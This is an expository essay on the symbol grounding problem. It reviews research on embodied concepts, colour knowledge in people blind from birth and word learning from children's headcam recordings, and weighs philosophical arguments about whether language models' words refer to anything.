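The chimpanzees Sherman and Austin needed thousands of trials to learn how a handful of lexigrams went together. Most two-year-olds understand hundreds of words without such drilling. Harnad proposes that a child's first words name kinds of things the child can already pick out by perception, and that later words build on those. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people keep using their senses and their control of movement whenever they understand a word, even one they learned decades ago.

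### Perceptual symbols

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) argued that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive. When someone looks at a dog, many groups of neurons become active. Attention selects part of this activity, such as the part that registers the dog's shape, and the brain stores a record of it. Later the brain can partly reactivate the record when no dog is present. Barsalou calls this record a *perceptual symbol*. It is a pattern of neural activity, with or without a conscious image. Records of the same kind of thing collect into a *simulator*, which can produce endless variations of that thing, such as a dog asleep or a dog chasing a ball. The word "dog" becomes attached to the simulator and can activate it.

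Barsalou calls these records *modal*, because they belong to a particular sense or to the control of movement. A label such as ELEPHANT in a LISP program is *amodal*, because it would look the same whether the program had learned about elephants by sight, by touch or from typed text. Barsalou uses "symbol" more broadly than Chalmers does, since a perceptual symbol partly resembles the perception that produced it and so its form isn't arbitrary.

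Philosophers had long objected that stored perceptions can't be concepts. A photograph of a picnic records the light from a tree without classifying anything as a tree, and a photograph of snow doesn't combine with one of a ball to form the idea of a snowball. Barsalou answers that the brain stores selected parts of experiences, and that simulators for these parts can combine. Applying a simulator to something in view also amounts to a claim about it, which can be true or false.

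Barsalou uses the symbol grounding problem to argue against amodal symbols. Suppose the brain has an amodal label for dogs and connects it to perceptual memories of dogs, much as Harnad's hybrid connects "horse" to a filter. Barsalou says the label is then redundant, because the memories already do everything it is supposed to do. But Harnad's design includes names so that the system can combine them, so the label is redundant only if perceptual records can be combined equally well. Barsalou outlines how they might be, but he acknowledges that his theory doesn't explain how the brain computes the fit between one representation and another, or what limits the combinations.

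In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza defended the opposite view. They hold that concepts are abstract and separate from the senses, but that activity spreads from a concept to the systems connected with it. Hearing "hammer" first activates the concept, and the activity then reaches areas that control the hand. Mahon and Caramazza compare this to Pavlov's dogs, which reliably salivated at the sound of a bell but didn't recognize the bell by salivating. On this view, sensory and motor detail enriches a concept on a particular occasion, but a person could lose the detail and keep the concept.

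Both theories therefore predict that the word "kick" will activate brain areas that control the leg. They disagree about whether a person would still understand the word without that activation.

### Reading "lick", "pick" and "kick"

Different places along a strip of the brain control the face, arms and legs, which makes the shared prediction easy to test. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, scanned 14 people as they silently read 50 words for actions of the face, such as "lick", 50 for the arm, such as "pick", and 50 for the leg, such as "kick". The three sets of words were similar in length, in how common they were and in how easy they were to picture. The readers didn't know the purpose of the experiment and were told to keep still. In separate scans, they moved a foot, a finger or the tongue to show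 where each person's brain controlled these movements.

Arm words activated some of the same brain areas as moving a finger, and leg words some of the same areas as moving a foot. Face words activated an area close to the one for tongue movements, but the two didn't overlap. Hauk and colleagues suggest that this lack of overlap is because many of their face words, such as "bite" and "chew", involve the jaw more than the tongue. Eight other people rated the face words only 3.0 out of 7 for involving the tongue, while they rated the arm words 5.2 for the hand and the leg words 5.1 for the foot.

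One of their statistical tests is weaker than it looks. Each area responded more to its own kind of word than to the other two kinds, but the researchers had chosen each area for its response to that kind of word in the same scans. The overlap with real movements is better evidence because it relies on separate scans.

Hauk and colleagues explain the result with Hebb's rule. A child often hears "kick" while kicking, which would link the neurons for the word to those for the action. But this learning would also happen if Mahon and Caramazza were right. The scanner measures blood flow, which changes over several seconds, while understanding a word takes a fraction of a second, so the scans can't show whether the activity in the leg area is part of understanding "kick" or follows from it. Pulvermüller's earlier electrical recordings found differences between kinds of action words after about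 200 milliseconds. This is early, but activity might also have spread from an abstract concept by then.

Later results are mixed. The review *At the Mercy of Strategies* describes an experiment in which people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Simple verbs of movement activated the brain areas for sensation and movement, but verbs like "comprehend", which contains an old stem for grasping, did not. So the response seems to depend on a word's meaning, not its spelling. But another review, *Action/Verb processing*, reports brain imaging in which the areas for hand and leg actions overlapped, which does not fit the theory. Mollo, Pulvermüller and Hauk (2016), two of whom were among the original researchers, wrote in *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words* that important questions about how this activity affects people's use of language were still unanswered.

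Brain damage can show what understanding depends on. Barsalou cites patients whose damaged visual systems left them with poor knowledge of things people know mainly by sight, such as birds. Mahon and Caramazza cite patients who can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one. Knowing how to swing a hammer is therefore probably not essential to the concept, though these patients may still have other perceptual knowledge of hammers.

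### Sentences and movements of the hand

Researchers have also looked for effects on understanding by having people move while they listen or read. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people whether sentences made sense. To answer yes, a person had to move a hand either towards the body or away from it. Responses took about 1,766 milliseconds on average, and were 155 milliseconds (nearly 9%) faster when this movement matched the one in the sentence, as when someone moved towards the body after reading "Art handed you the pen". This *action-sentence compatibility effect* became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that people simulate what they read.

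Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large attempt to repeat the result. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, ran the same experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed the responses of 1,278 people. Each person held down a key, listened to a sentence, and released the key if the sentence made sense, in order to press another key nearer to the body or farther away. These are the average times from the start of the sentence to the release of the key, for the 903 native speakers of English:

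| Sentence | Then moved towards the body | Then moved away |
|---|---|---|
| "Art handed you the pen" | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| "You handed Art the pen" | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

If matching helped, the top left and bottom right times would add up to less than the other two, but both pairs add up to 3,870. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the analysis put the average effect for native speakers within about half a percent of zero. The researchers had said beforehand that they would treat any effect under 2.5% as negligible.

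*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a joint review by researchers in the field, responds that the average may hide opposite effects in different people. In almost every laboratory, individual results formed two clusters, one of people who were faster when the movements matched and one of people who were slower. If simulating a movement helps some people make it and hinders others, the two effects could cancel out.

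The experiment's design might also have produced the clusters. The experiment had four versions, each with about ten sentences in each combination of sentence and movement. The recordings lasted from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds, and response times were measured from the start of the recording. If one version happened to put more of the long sentences into the matching combinations, everyone who got that version would seem slower when the movements matched, and another version would produce the reverse. Morey and colleagues also found signs that differences between sentences make the effect unreliable. If both faster and slower responses count as support for a theory, the theory has to predict which people will show which.

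Even if the effect had been reliable, its cause would have been uncertain. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that many of the sentences end in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy", so people may have been responding to those last words rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

Morey and colleagues conclude that their result undermines experiments like this one but not the brain imaging. That is fair, but the imaging shows only that words activate brain areas for movement. It doesn't show that this activity affects what people do, as the 2002 experiment had seemed to.

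### What people blind from birth know

John Locke described a blind man who studied hard to learn what colours were and then announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought the story showed that nobody can learn the meaning of a colour word from other words. If he was right, people blind from birth should have only scattered facts about colour.

According to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind and sighted adults reason about colour in similar ways. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They drew the same distinctions for invented objects, which nobody could have described to them. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are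 yellow, so they had learned how colour works better than they had learned the colours of particular things.

Kim and Bedny's earlier research on animals suggests how blind people learn such things. They compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with sighted adults. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about colour, even though a fact like "elephants are grey" is very easy to put into words, which suggests that the blind adults did not rely mainly on remembered descriptions. They seemed to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

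Other studies found similar gaps. *Haptic Compensation* also mentions an experiment by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people shared much of their knowledge with sighted people but differed in the details, especially about animals. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life also tend to think red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

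Blindness seems to affect people's detailed knowledge of animals more than it affects how the brain specializes for living things. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagree about how similar birds such as crows and doves are. But the same parts of the brain respond distinctively to living things in both groups, so this specialization can't come from seeing animals.

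This is strong evidence that a person can understand a word without having perceived its referent through the usual sense, but not that people can understand words without perceiving anything. Someone blind from birth has touched cats, heard traffic and felt the heat of a stove, and can draw on these experiences when others talk about what they see. Barsalou could accept most of these findings if he allowed that simulators for touch and sound can largely make up for missing visual ones. The findings are harder to reconcile with a simple version of Harnad's proposal, because some people learn a good deal of what "red" means from other words, even though it seems an ideal example of a word that people must learn by perceiving. The words that need direct grounding must therefore vary from person to person.

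### How a child finds what a word names

Seeing what adults are talking about isn't enough for a child to learn the word for it. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "animal", "white" or "let's go hunting". Pointing at the rabbit wouldn't show which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its ear and its fur. Some rival meanings, such as "undetached rabbit parts", are correct on exactly the same occasions as "rabbit".

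A child can rule out many possible meanings of a word by comparing the situations in which they hear it. Suppose a child hears "ball" when a ball, a shoe and a dog are in view, and later hears it when a ball and a cup are in view. Only the ball was there both times. Psychologists call this *cross-situational learning*. In 2008 Linda Smith and Chen Yu showed in the laboratory that 12- and 14-month-old babies can do it. The babies saw two objects at a time and heard two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. Six words and six objects recurred in different pairs. After a few minutes, the babies tended to look at the right object when they heard its word.

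Comparing the occasions when a word is used doesn't help a child choose between possible referents that are always present together, such as a ball and its surface. Many psychologists think children start by assuming that a new word names a whole object, and that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Children may never consider Quine's strangest alternatives.

Children also pay attention to the speaker. In a 1991 experiment by Dare Baldwin, an adult named a toy while the toddler was looking at a different one. The toddlers tended to check where the adult was looking, and they avoided connecting the word with the wrong toy. *Joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so, greatly reduces the number of possible referents.

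### A network that learned from one child's recordings

Researchers disagree about how much of this children need. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much can be learned by comparing occasions alone. It used 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking life and contain 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances that people had transcribed.

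One neural network turned each frame into a vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the vectors of a frame and an utterance more alike if they had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. If $v_i$ is the vector for frame *i* and $u_i$ is the vector for its utterance, the training reduces

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

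where *N* is the number of pairs in a batch and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the training distinguishes similar scores. The fraction is in effect the probability that the network matches frame *i* with the right utterance. For example, suppose a batch has two pairs and τ is 1. If the frame scores 0 with both utterances, the probability is 0.5. If it scores 2 with its own utterance and 0 with the other, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. A second formula does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames.

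In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. The first set of pictures came from the child's recordings and covered 22 categories. The second set contained photographs of single objects on a white background, in 64 categories.

| Network | Child's recordings | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Trained with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
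| Trained with a vision network that had learned nothing | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

So the network learned many names from what the child saw and heard, without anyone labelling the frames, but it scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 new categories. One of its mistakes is a real case of Quine's problem. The adults in the recordings mostly mentioned the child's hands when he was playing in sand, so the network associated "hand" with sand.

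Vong and colleagues conclude that word learning can begin without strong built-in assumptions. The network had some help that a child doesn't get, including written words separated by spaces and repeated passes through the recordings. It also benefited from the child's own attention, which had already selected much of what was recorded as he turned towards things and picked them up, and from his parents' talk about what he was doing.

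Several newer studies remove some of these doubts. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children and trained separate networks on each child's recordings. On 41 categories, the best networks for the three children got 51%, 49% and 43% right. The parents of the child whose network scored lowest often discussed things that weren't in view. The network in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learned from a single pass through the recordings in their original order, as a child has to. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network that tracks objects from frame to frame before it connects them with words, which raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. This small gain is some support for the idea that it helps to assume words name whole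 objects.

The largest study so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that learning to see is harder than connecting words with objects. It used 2,441 hours of recordings from 48 children. The best network got 81.6% right on photographs of 60 kinds of object, but it relied on a vision model trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. Networks that learned to see only from the children's recordings did far worse. A network that already has good vision can therefore learn many names from ordinary family talk. This fits Harnad's view that a system must be able to sort things before it can name them, but it leaves open how children learn to see so well from much less visual experience.

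Frank and colleagues also found that most utterances were useless for learning names. An automatic check suggested that only 10% referred to something visible in the frame, and a comparison with people's judgements put the true figure nearer 16%. A network trained only on the useful utterances scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all of them. Children may find the useful utterances through joint attention, since a child who notices what a speaker is looking at can tell when a word refers to something in view.

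One-year-olds know few of the tested words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the recordings contain. During their second year they learn very quickly and overtake the networks. Better memory, attention and understanding of other people could all contribute. The networks show that a child could learn many nouns by comparing the occasions on which they are heard, but not that children actually learn them this way.

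### Words for things nobody can point to

All these tests use nouns for visible things, but some of children's earliest words don't name visible things. Frank and colleagues mention "no" and "uh oh", which children can learn from what people do and feel in recurring situations. Learning other words depends more on the surrounding sentence. A picture can't show what "think" means, but a child who hears "Mary thinks that the dog is outside" can tell from "that the dog is outside" that the verb relates Mary to a possible fact, as verbs of thinking and saying do.

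The meaning of "justice" is harder to explain. Barsalou holds that people understand abstract words by simulating outward events together with inner experiences. To grasp "true", for instance, a person might imagine what a statement describes, look at the scene and register that the two match. A similar account of "justice" could start with the anger of a child whose brother gets a bigger slice of cake. But the word also applies to trials and taxes, which have no visible resemblance to that scene. Imagining a courtroom doesn't help much, since a court can be unjust. Two people who feel differently about a tax can also mean the same thing when they argue over whether it is just. Children probably begin to learn the word from experiences of unfairness, but they also need the reasons and comparisons that people offer when they disagree.

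*Consensus Paper* notes that colour is an abstract idea for someone blind from birth. How abstract a word is depends partly on who is using it, so no one could sort a dictionary once and for all into words people learn by perceiving and words they learn from other words.

People can use some words to refer to things without knowing a good definition. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that both were common trees that lose their leaves, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and not to beeches. Putnam explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*, in which some speakers can recognize elms and everyone else uses the word intending to refer to whatever those speakers call elms. People who have never seen red can refer to it in much the same way.

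Relying on others also makes it possible to use a word wrongly. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man with arthritis in his joints tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. The man accepts the correction rather than replying that he means something else by "arthritis". So his belief was false, even though his own idea of arthritis covered the thigh. A person can thus be wrong about a word because other speakers know better, whereas the foragers and the frog could be wrong only because of what happened to them or their ancestors.

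The figures for a dictionary's smallest starting vocabulary apply to a solitary reader. A person among other speakers, by contrast, can refer to elms even if they can't recognize one and don't know a definition that excludes beeches. They still can't pick out the elms in a wood, as a botanist can. Relying on others also works less well for a word like "justice", because no one has the authority over it that botanists have over "elm". Even for "elm", somebody has to be able to recognize the tree, and the person relying on them must understand enough of what other people say and do to use their knowledge.

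## What language models show about grounding

A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other speakers can recognize them. A language model trained only on text learns how to use the word "elm" entirely from what people have written. Harnad considered such a learner in a footnote in 1990, long before anyone could build one.

In a footnote, Harnad extended his claim about the Chinese dictionary to all of Chinese literature, including computer programs and everything else people can put into symbols. This nearly describes the text that companies now use to train language models. In another footnote, he limited the problem to models of the mind, since engineers who get the performance they want have no reason to need the symbols to mean anything to the machine.

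Language models now hold long conversations in Chinese, translate it, and write large programs. In November 2026 one of them, guided by a mathematician, wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's kernel accepted. The footnote about literature was wrong if "learning Chinese" means becoming able to use it in conversation. But if it means coming to know what the words refer to, good performance doesn't refute the footnote, since Searle already assumed that the man in the room gives perfect answers. The footnote about AI in general has held up well, at least for tasks done in text.

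In a third footnote, Harnad described programs that could answer sensible questions about a scene but not whether a telephone stays in the room after someone hangs up and leaves. He thought programmers would never anticipate all such cases, because the programs' knowledge was ungrounded. Language models handle this case easily, though nobody wrote the answer in. Such errors seem to have come from programmers entering knowledge by hand, so their presence in 1990 didn't show why the programs failed, and a system that avoids them isn't necessarily grounded.

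### Arbitrary tokens and learned vectors

A language model's input and output are symbolic, but the computation between them is mostly sub-symbolic. Its text tokens are as arbitrary as the label ELEPHANT, and the model converts them to vectors to compute on them. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program calculates an error of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If "coffee" comes after "a cup of", the error is about 2.3 if the model gave "coffee" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.22 if it gave 0.8. The program then uses backpropagation to adjust the model's weights and reduce the error.

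The vectors that result are not arbitrary. Linguists in the 1950s proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar company, which is called the *distributional hypothesis*. Suppose we count how often three words occur near three others:

| | Near "drink" | Near "hot" | Near "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| tea | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Treating each row as a vector, we can measure how alike two words are by the cosine of the angle between them:

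$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Coffee and tea score 98/(10 × 9.90), or about 0.99. Coffee and truck score 6/(10 × 9.06), or about 0.07. A language model doesn't keep a table of counts, but learning to predict the next token also produces similar vectors for words with similar uses.

If we replaced every word in the training text with a code such as G1073, the codes for coffee and tea would still score 0.99. The vectors reflect how people use the words, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether coffee exists. A system that computes on vectors instead of symbols therefore still seems unable to connect its representations to anything outside them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*.

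Harnad doesn't accept the new name. In his blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he replies that the numbers in a vector are also symbols, which a computer handles by shape. This is true of the numbers, but it overlooks Chalmers's distinction, since the symbols for single activations could be meaningless while the patterns they form have meaning. The disagreement has little effect on the rest of the debate, because both sides think that switching from symbols to vectors doesn't solve the grounding problem by itself.

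### The octopus on the cable

The best-known case against meaning in language models is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They defined *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.

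In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk but would be exposed by questions about anything new and practical, such as building a coconut catapult.

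Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. So in their version of the story, the islanders might never notice the change. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to mean something only to the islanders.

The failed prediction matters less than it might seem, because the octopus overheard only two people, while language models are trained on a great deal of text about catapults. But without the prediction, the story is no longer evidence about what training on form can achieve. It relies on our intuition that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, and that intuition combines several claims. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that critics often use "lack of understanding" to mean both that a model's words have no connection to their referents and that the model has no intention to communicate. A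 model could have states that refer to coconuts even if it had no such intention.

### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in at least five ways:

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the feel of a kick |
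| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor", "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Asking someone to rephrase a remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of facts | A diagnostic program looking up symptoms |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to other representations. A database of facts about Paris needs grounding as much as the word "Paris" does, and two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if their own representations are already about something.

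To show that sensorimotor grounding isn't enough, they imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from millions of people with the implant. Its representation of "dog" would have rich links to barking and fur. But the network would have only recordings of other people's dealings with dogs, much as a language model has only other people's sentences. So if second-hand contact with the world prevents a language model from referring, it also prevents the network from referring.

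The example is good, but it doesn't refute Harnad. In his 2023 post, he agrees that the connection between words and referents is what matters. For him, "apples" is directly grounded if its user can recognize apples and handle them in the world. Direct grounding is therefore an ability rather than a link between two representations, and a network that only predicts recordings doesn't have it.

### Two conditions for reference

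In their own account, Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow from theories that use biological function to explain what a bacterium's or a frog's signals mean. They say that a state of a language model refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state for carrying that information.

Text-only models can meet the information requirement indirectly. People write about dogs and rainstorms after dealing with them, so text carries information about the world. Sometimes the order of words follows the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have learned about enriched uranium only from what others say, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in this chain of communication.

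The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because training on text rewards a model for predicting words, whether or not they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later stage of training that works roughly like this:

1. The model gives several answers to the same question.
2. People rank the answers by standards that include truthfulness.
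3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

In the usual method, the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training fits these to people's choices by the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

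If *A* scores 2 points more than *B*, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time.

Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a 2026 article about their paper that internal states that help a model give true answers persist through this stage because of the information they carry. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed to do what training selected it for. A language model can therefore misrepresent the world, which FOTOC, the robot Taddeo and Floridi designed, could not do on its own.

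But people can reward only answers they believe. If most of them wrongly think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, the formula gives a higher score to the answer that agrees with them. Training then selects states for producing what people accept as true, and by that standard the answer about the Great Wall succeeds. The frog's signal has the same ambiguity between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing". Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the company told people to reward truth. But the standard would then depend on what the company intended, and the meaning would start to look derived.

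Companies also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A wrong answer fails even if everyone involved believes it. This gives a firmer standard of error for words about programs and numbers than for words about dogs.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 article, objected that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour, and that people judge success in both cases. A defender can accept that the controller has some very simple content, but this would make reference a much smaller achievement than it sounds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use the referential grounding of language models is if it isn't evidence that they understand language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim about understanding. They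 conclude only that a model's states can be about something without anyone interpreting them, but that is still what Harnad asked about in 1990.

They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough, and mention networks that learn board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate network to identify the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained transformer. When the researchers changed the activations as if one disc had been flipped, the transformer mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

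So the transformer had built something like a board because this helped it predict moves. It is less clear that its states refer to anything in the world, because many of the training games never took place on a real board. A computer generated them by choosing legal moves at random.

### Borrowed reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a simpler reason in 2024 to think that the words in a language model's output refer to things. They argued that models receive words with a history of use, rather than bare strings of letters as Bender and Koller supposed. On the *externalist* view of reference, that history determines what a word refers to.

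The philosopher Saul Kripke supported this view with the example of Giuseppe Peano. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had published earlier. Yet when they say "Peano", they refer to Peano and not Dedekind, because they picked up the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. In 2025, Steffen Koch made a similar case for language models' use of names and some other terms.

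This is a strong argument that the word "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, but it doesn't show that the word means anything *to* the model. A photocopier that reproduces a page about Peano also produces a word with the right history, and nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anyone. A person who mentions Peano differs from the photocopier in some way, and the externalist has to say whether a language model is like the person or the photocopier in that respect.

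In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) says philosophers too often picture reference as a line from one word to one thing. We judge that another person refers to Paris because of many things the person can do, such as answering questions about it, accepting corrections, and telling Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses a *referential profile*.

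A person's profile for Paris may include having been there, while a model's comes entirely from text. Training spreads the model's profile over weights and activations, and the surrounding words determine which parts become active. As evidence for such profiles, Rhee cites studies that found features inside models for particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Rhee concludes that a model may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human practice.

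This separates a language model from a photocopier, which has nothing inside it that would treat the two cities differently. But a profile made of links between words can't by itself determine which city it describes, so Rhee still needs the history of the words. The argument from public behaviour may also prove more than Rhee wants, because if we attribute reference to other people based on what they can do, it is hard to see why a system that did all the same things would have only a derivative kind. The best answer is that a model trained only on text can't do some of those things, such as meeting someone at the Eiffel Tower.

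Cojocariu rejects the whole approach, arguing that grounding comes from an organism's encounters with a world that matters to it, and that very simple minds can have it without any representations. Cojocariu adds that a model's links to the world are inherited, and that tests conducted in language can't distinguish grounding from a mastery of language. This limited point about tests is right, and it implies that better scores on written questions will never settle the dispute either way.

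### Grounded for the reader

In an essay written as a conversation with ChatGPT, Harnad admits that the model's abilities surprised him but denies that it understands anything.

A person who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition, whether it comes from a teacher, a book or a language model. Harnad calls this *indirect grounding*. It requires the learner to already have grounded words, some of them grounded *directly* through the senses and actions. A language model has neither kind of grounding, and Harnad says its definitions hang from "verbal skyhooks". It can still give indirect grounding to users who already have the grounded words its definitions rely on.

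He gives the same answer to people who compare language models to blind people. Blind people can build on their direct experience of other things, but a model has no direct experience to start from.

Harnad also offers some hunches about why models do so well without grounding. One is that although single words don't resemble their referents, a huge number of sentences taken together may partly mirror the structure of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about the imprint the world leaves on text, but they use it to argue that models can refer, whereas Harnad uses it to explain how models can succeed without referring.

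A text-only model has no direct grounding by Harnad's definition. The central disagreement seems to me to be over his further claim that reference always requires some direct grounding, which needs an argument. Externalists think a person can refer to Napoleon without ever having met him. Harnad can reply that such a person has met other people and knows what "general" and "island" mean. Nobody has found a human being who refers to things without any direct grounding, so examples of people can't settle whether a language model could do so.

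Floridi and colleagues come to a conclusion close to Harnad's and express it in the mathematics of relations. They compare two ways in which a person in some situation *h* might reach conclusions about the world. By reading and interpreting reliable human writing, an ideally well-informed person could reach a set of conclusions $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. By asking a language model and interpreting its output, a person reaches the set $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model's answer is sound if

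$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Any conclusion from the model that is not in the human set counts as a hallucination. The framework also explains why vague questions are risky. Suppose two people type "How large is Paris?" and one means the town in Texas. The model receives the same prompt from both, so an answer is sure to be sound only if it is in both people's sets.

Their diagram has an arrow for experience from people to the world, but no such arrow on the model's route. They conclude that language models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but *circumvent* it, by using text that people have already grounded. The mathematics makes the account of errors more exact, but it doesn't support the conclusion about grounding, because the missing arrow is an assumption. The definition of hallucination also treats discoveries oddly, since an AI-written proof of the Riemann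 hypothesis would count as a hallucination unless the ideally well-informed person is a much better mathematician than anyone who had tried to prove it.

"Circumvent" fairly describes how engineers built useful machines, but whether a model that relies on human grounding ends up with states that refer to things is still an open question. Children also rely on words that other people have already grounded, although they have experiences to connect with those words.

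### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that both sides give reference too much importance. People understand many terms that have no referent, such as "perpetual motion machine". Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts and is used in reasoning. If they are right, we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another before we can decide whether it has meanings, and knowing that it was trained on text is not enough.

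This is a version of relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the usual objection to it, that many different networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something else must explain why ours fits the actual world. The six-word dictionary is a small example, because it describes days and nights as well as it describes summers and winters.

They make an exception for words like "and". Knowing what "and" means seems to consist only in knowing that "P and Q" follows from P together with Q, and that P and Q each follow from "P and Q". A language model that has learned these relations may therefore mean as much by "and" as anyone does. The exception might extend to arithmetic, since it is hard to say what the number 7 is apart from its relations to other numbers. In that case, the model that wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have a better claim to mean something by "prime"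 than by "coffee".

*Understanding AI* (2024) applies several philosophical theories of meaning to language models and concludes that they already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large amounts of text mirror the world. Researchers have tested how much of the world is mirrored in text, most often by studying colour and space.

### Colour and space from text

In 2021 Liétard and colleagues tried to use language models' vectors to predict the GPS coordinates of cities and countries and to tell which countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. These models were all much weaker than today's.

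Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave language models small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left". After a few examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 could use related words correctly for grids it hadn't seen. It could do this even when the researchers rotated the grids, so it can't have been relying only on the usual directions. In another task, they gave it some colour names with their numerical computer codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well at this too, though many web pages list colour names beside their codes.

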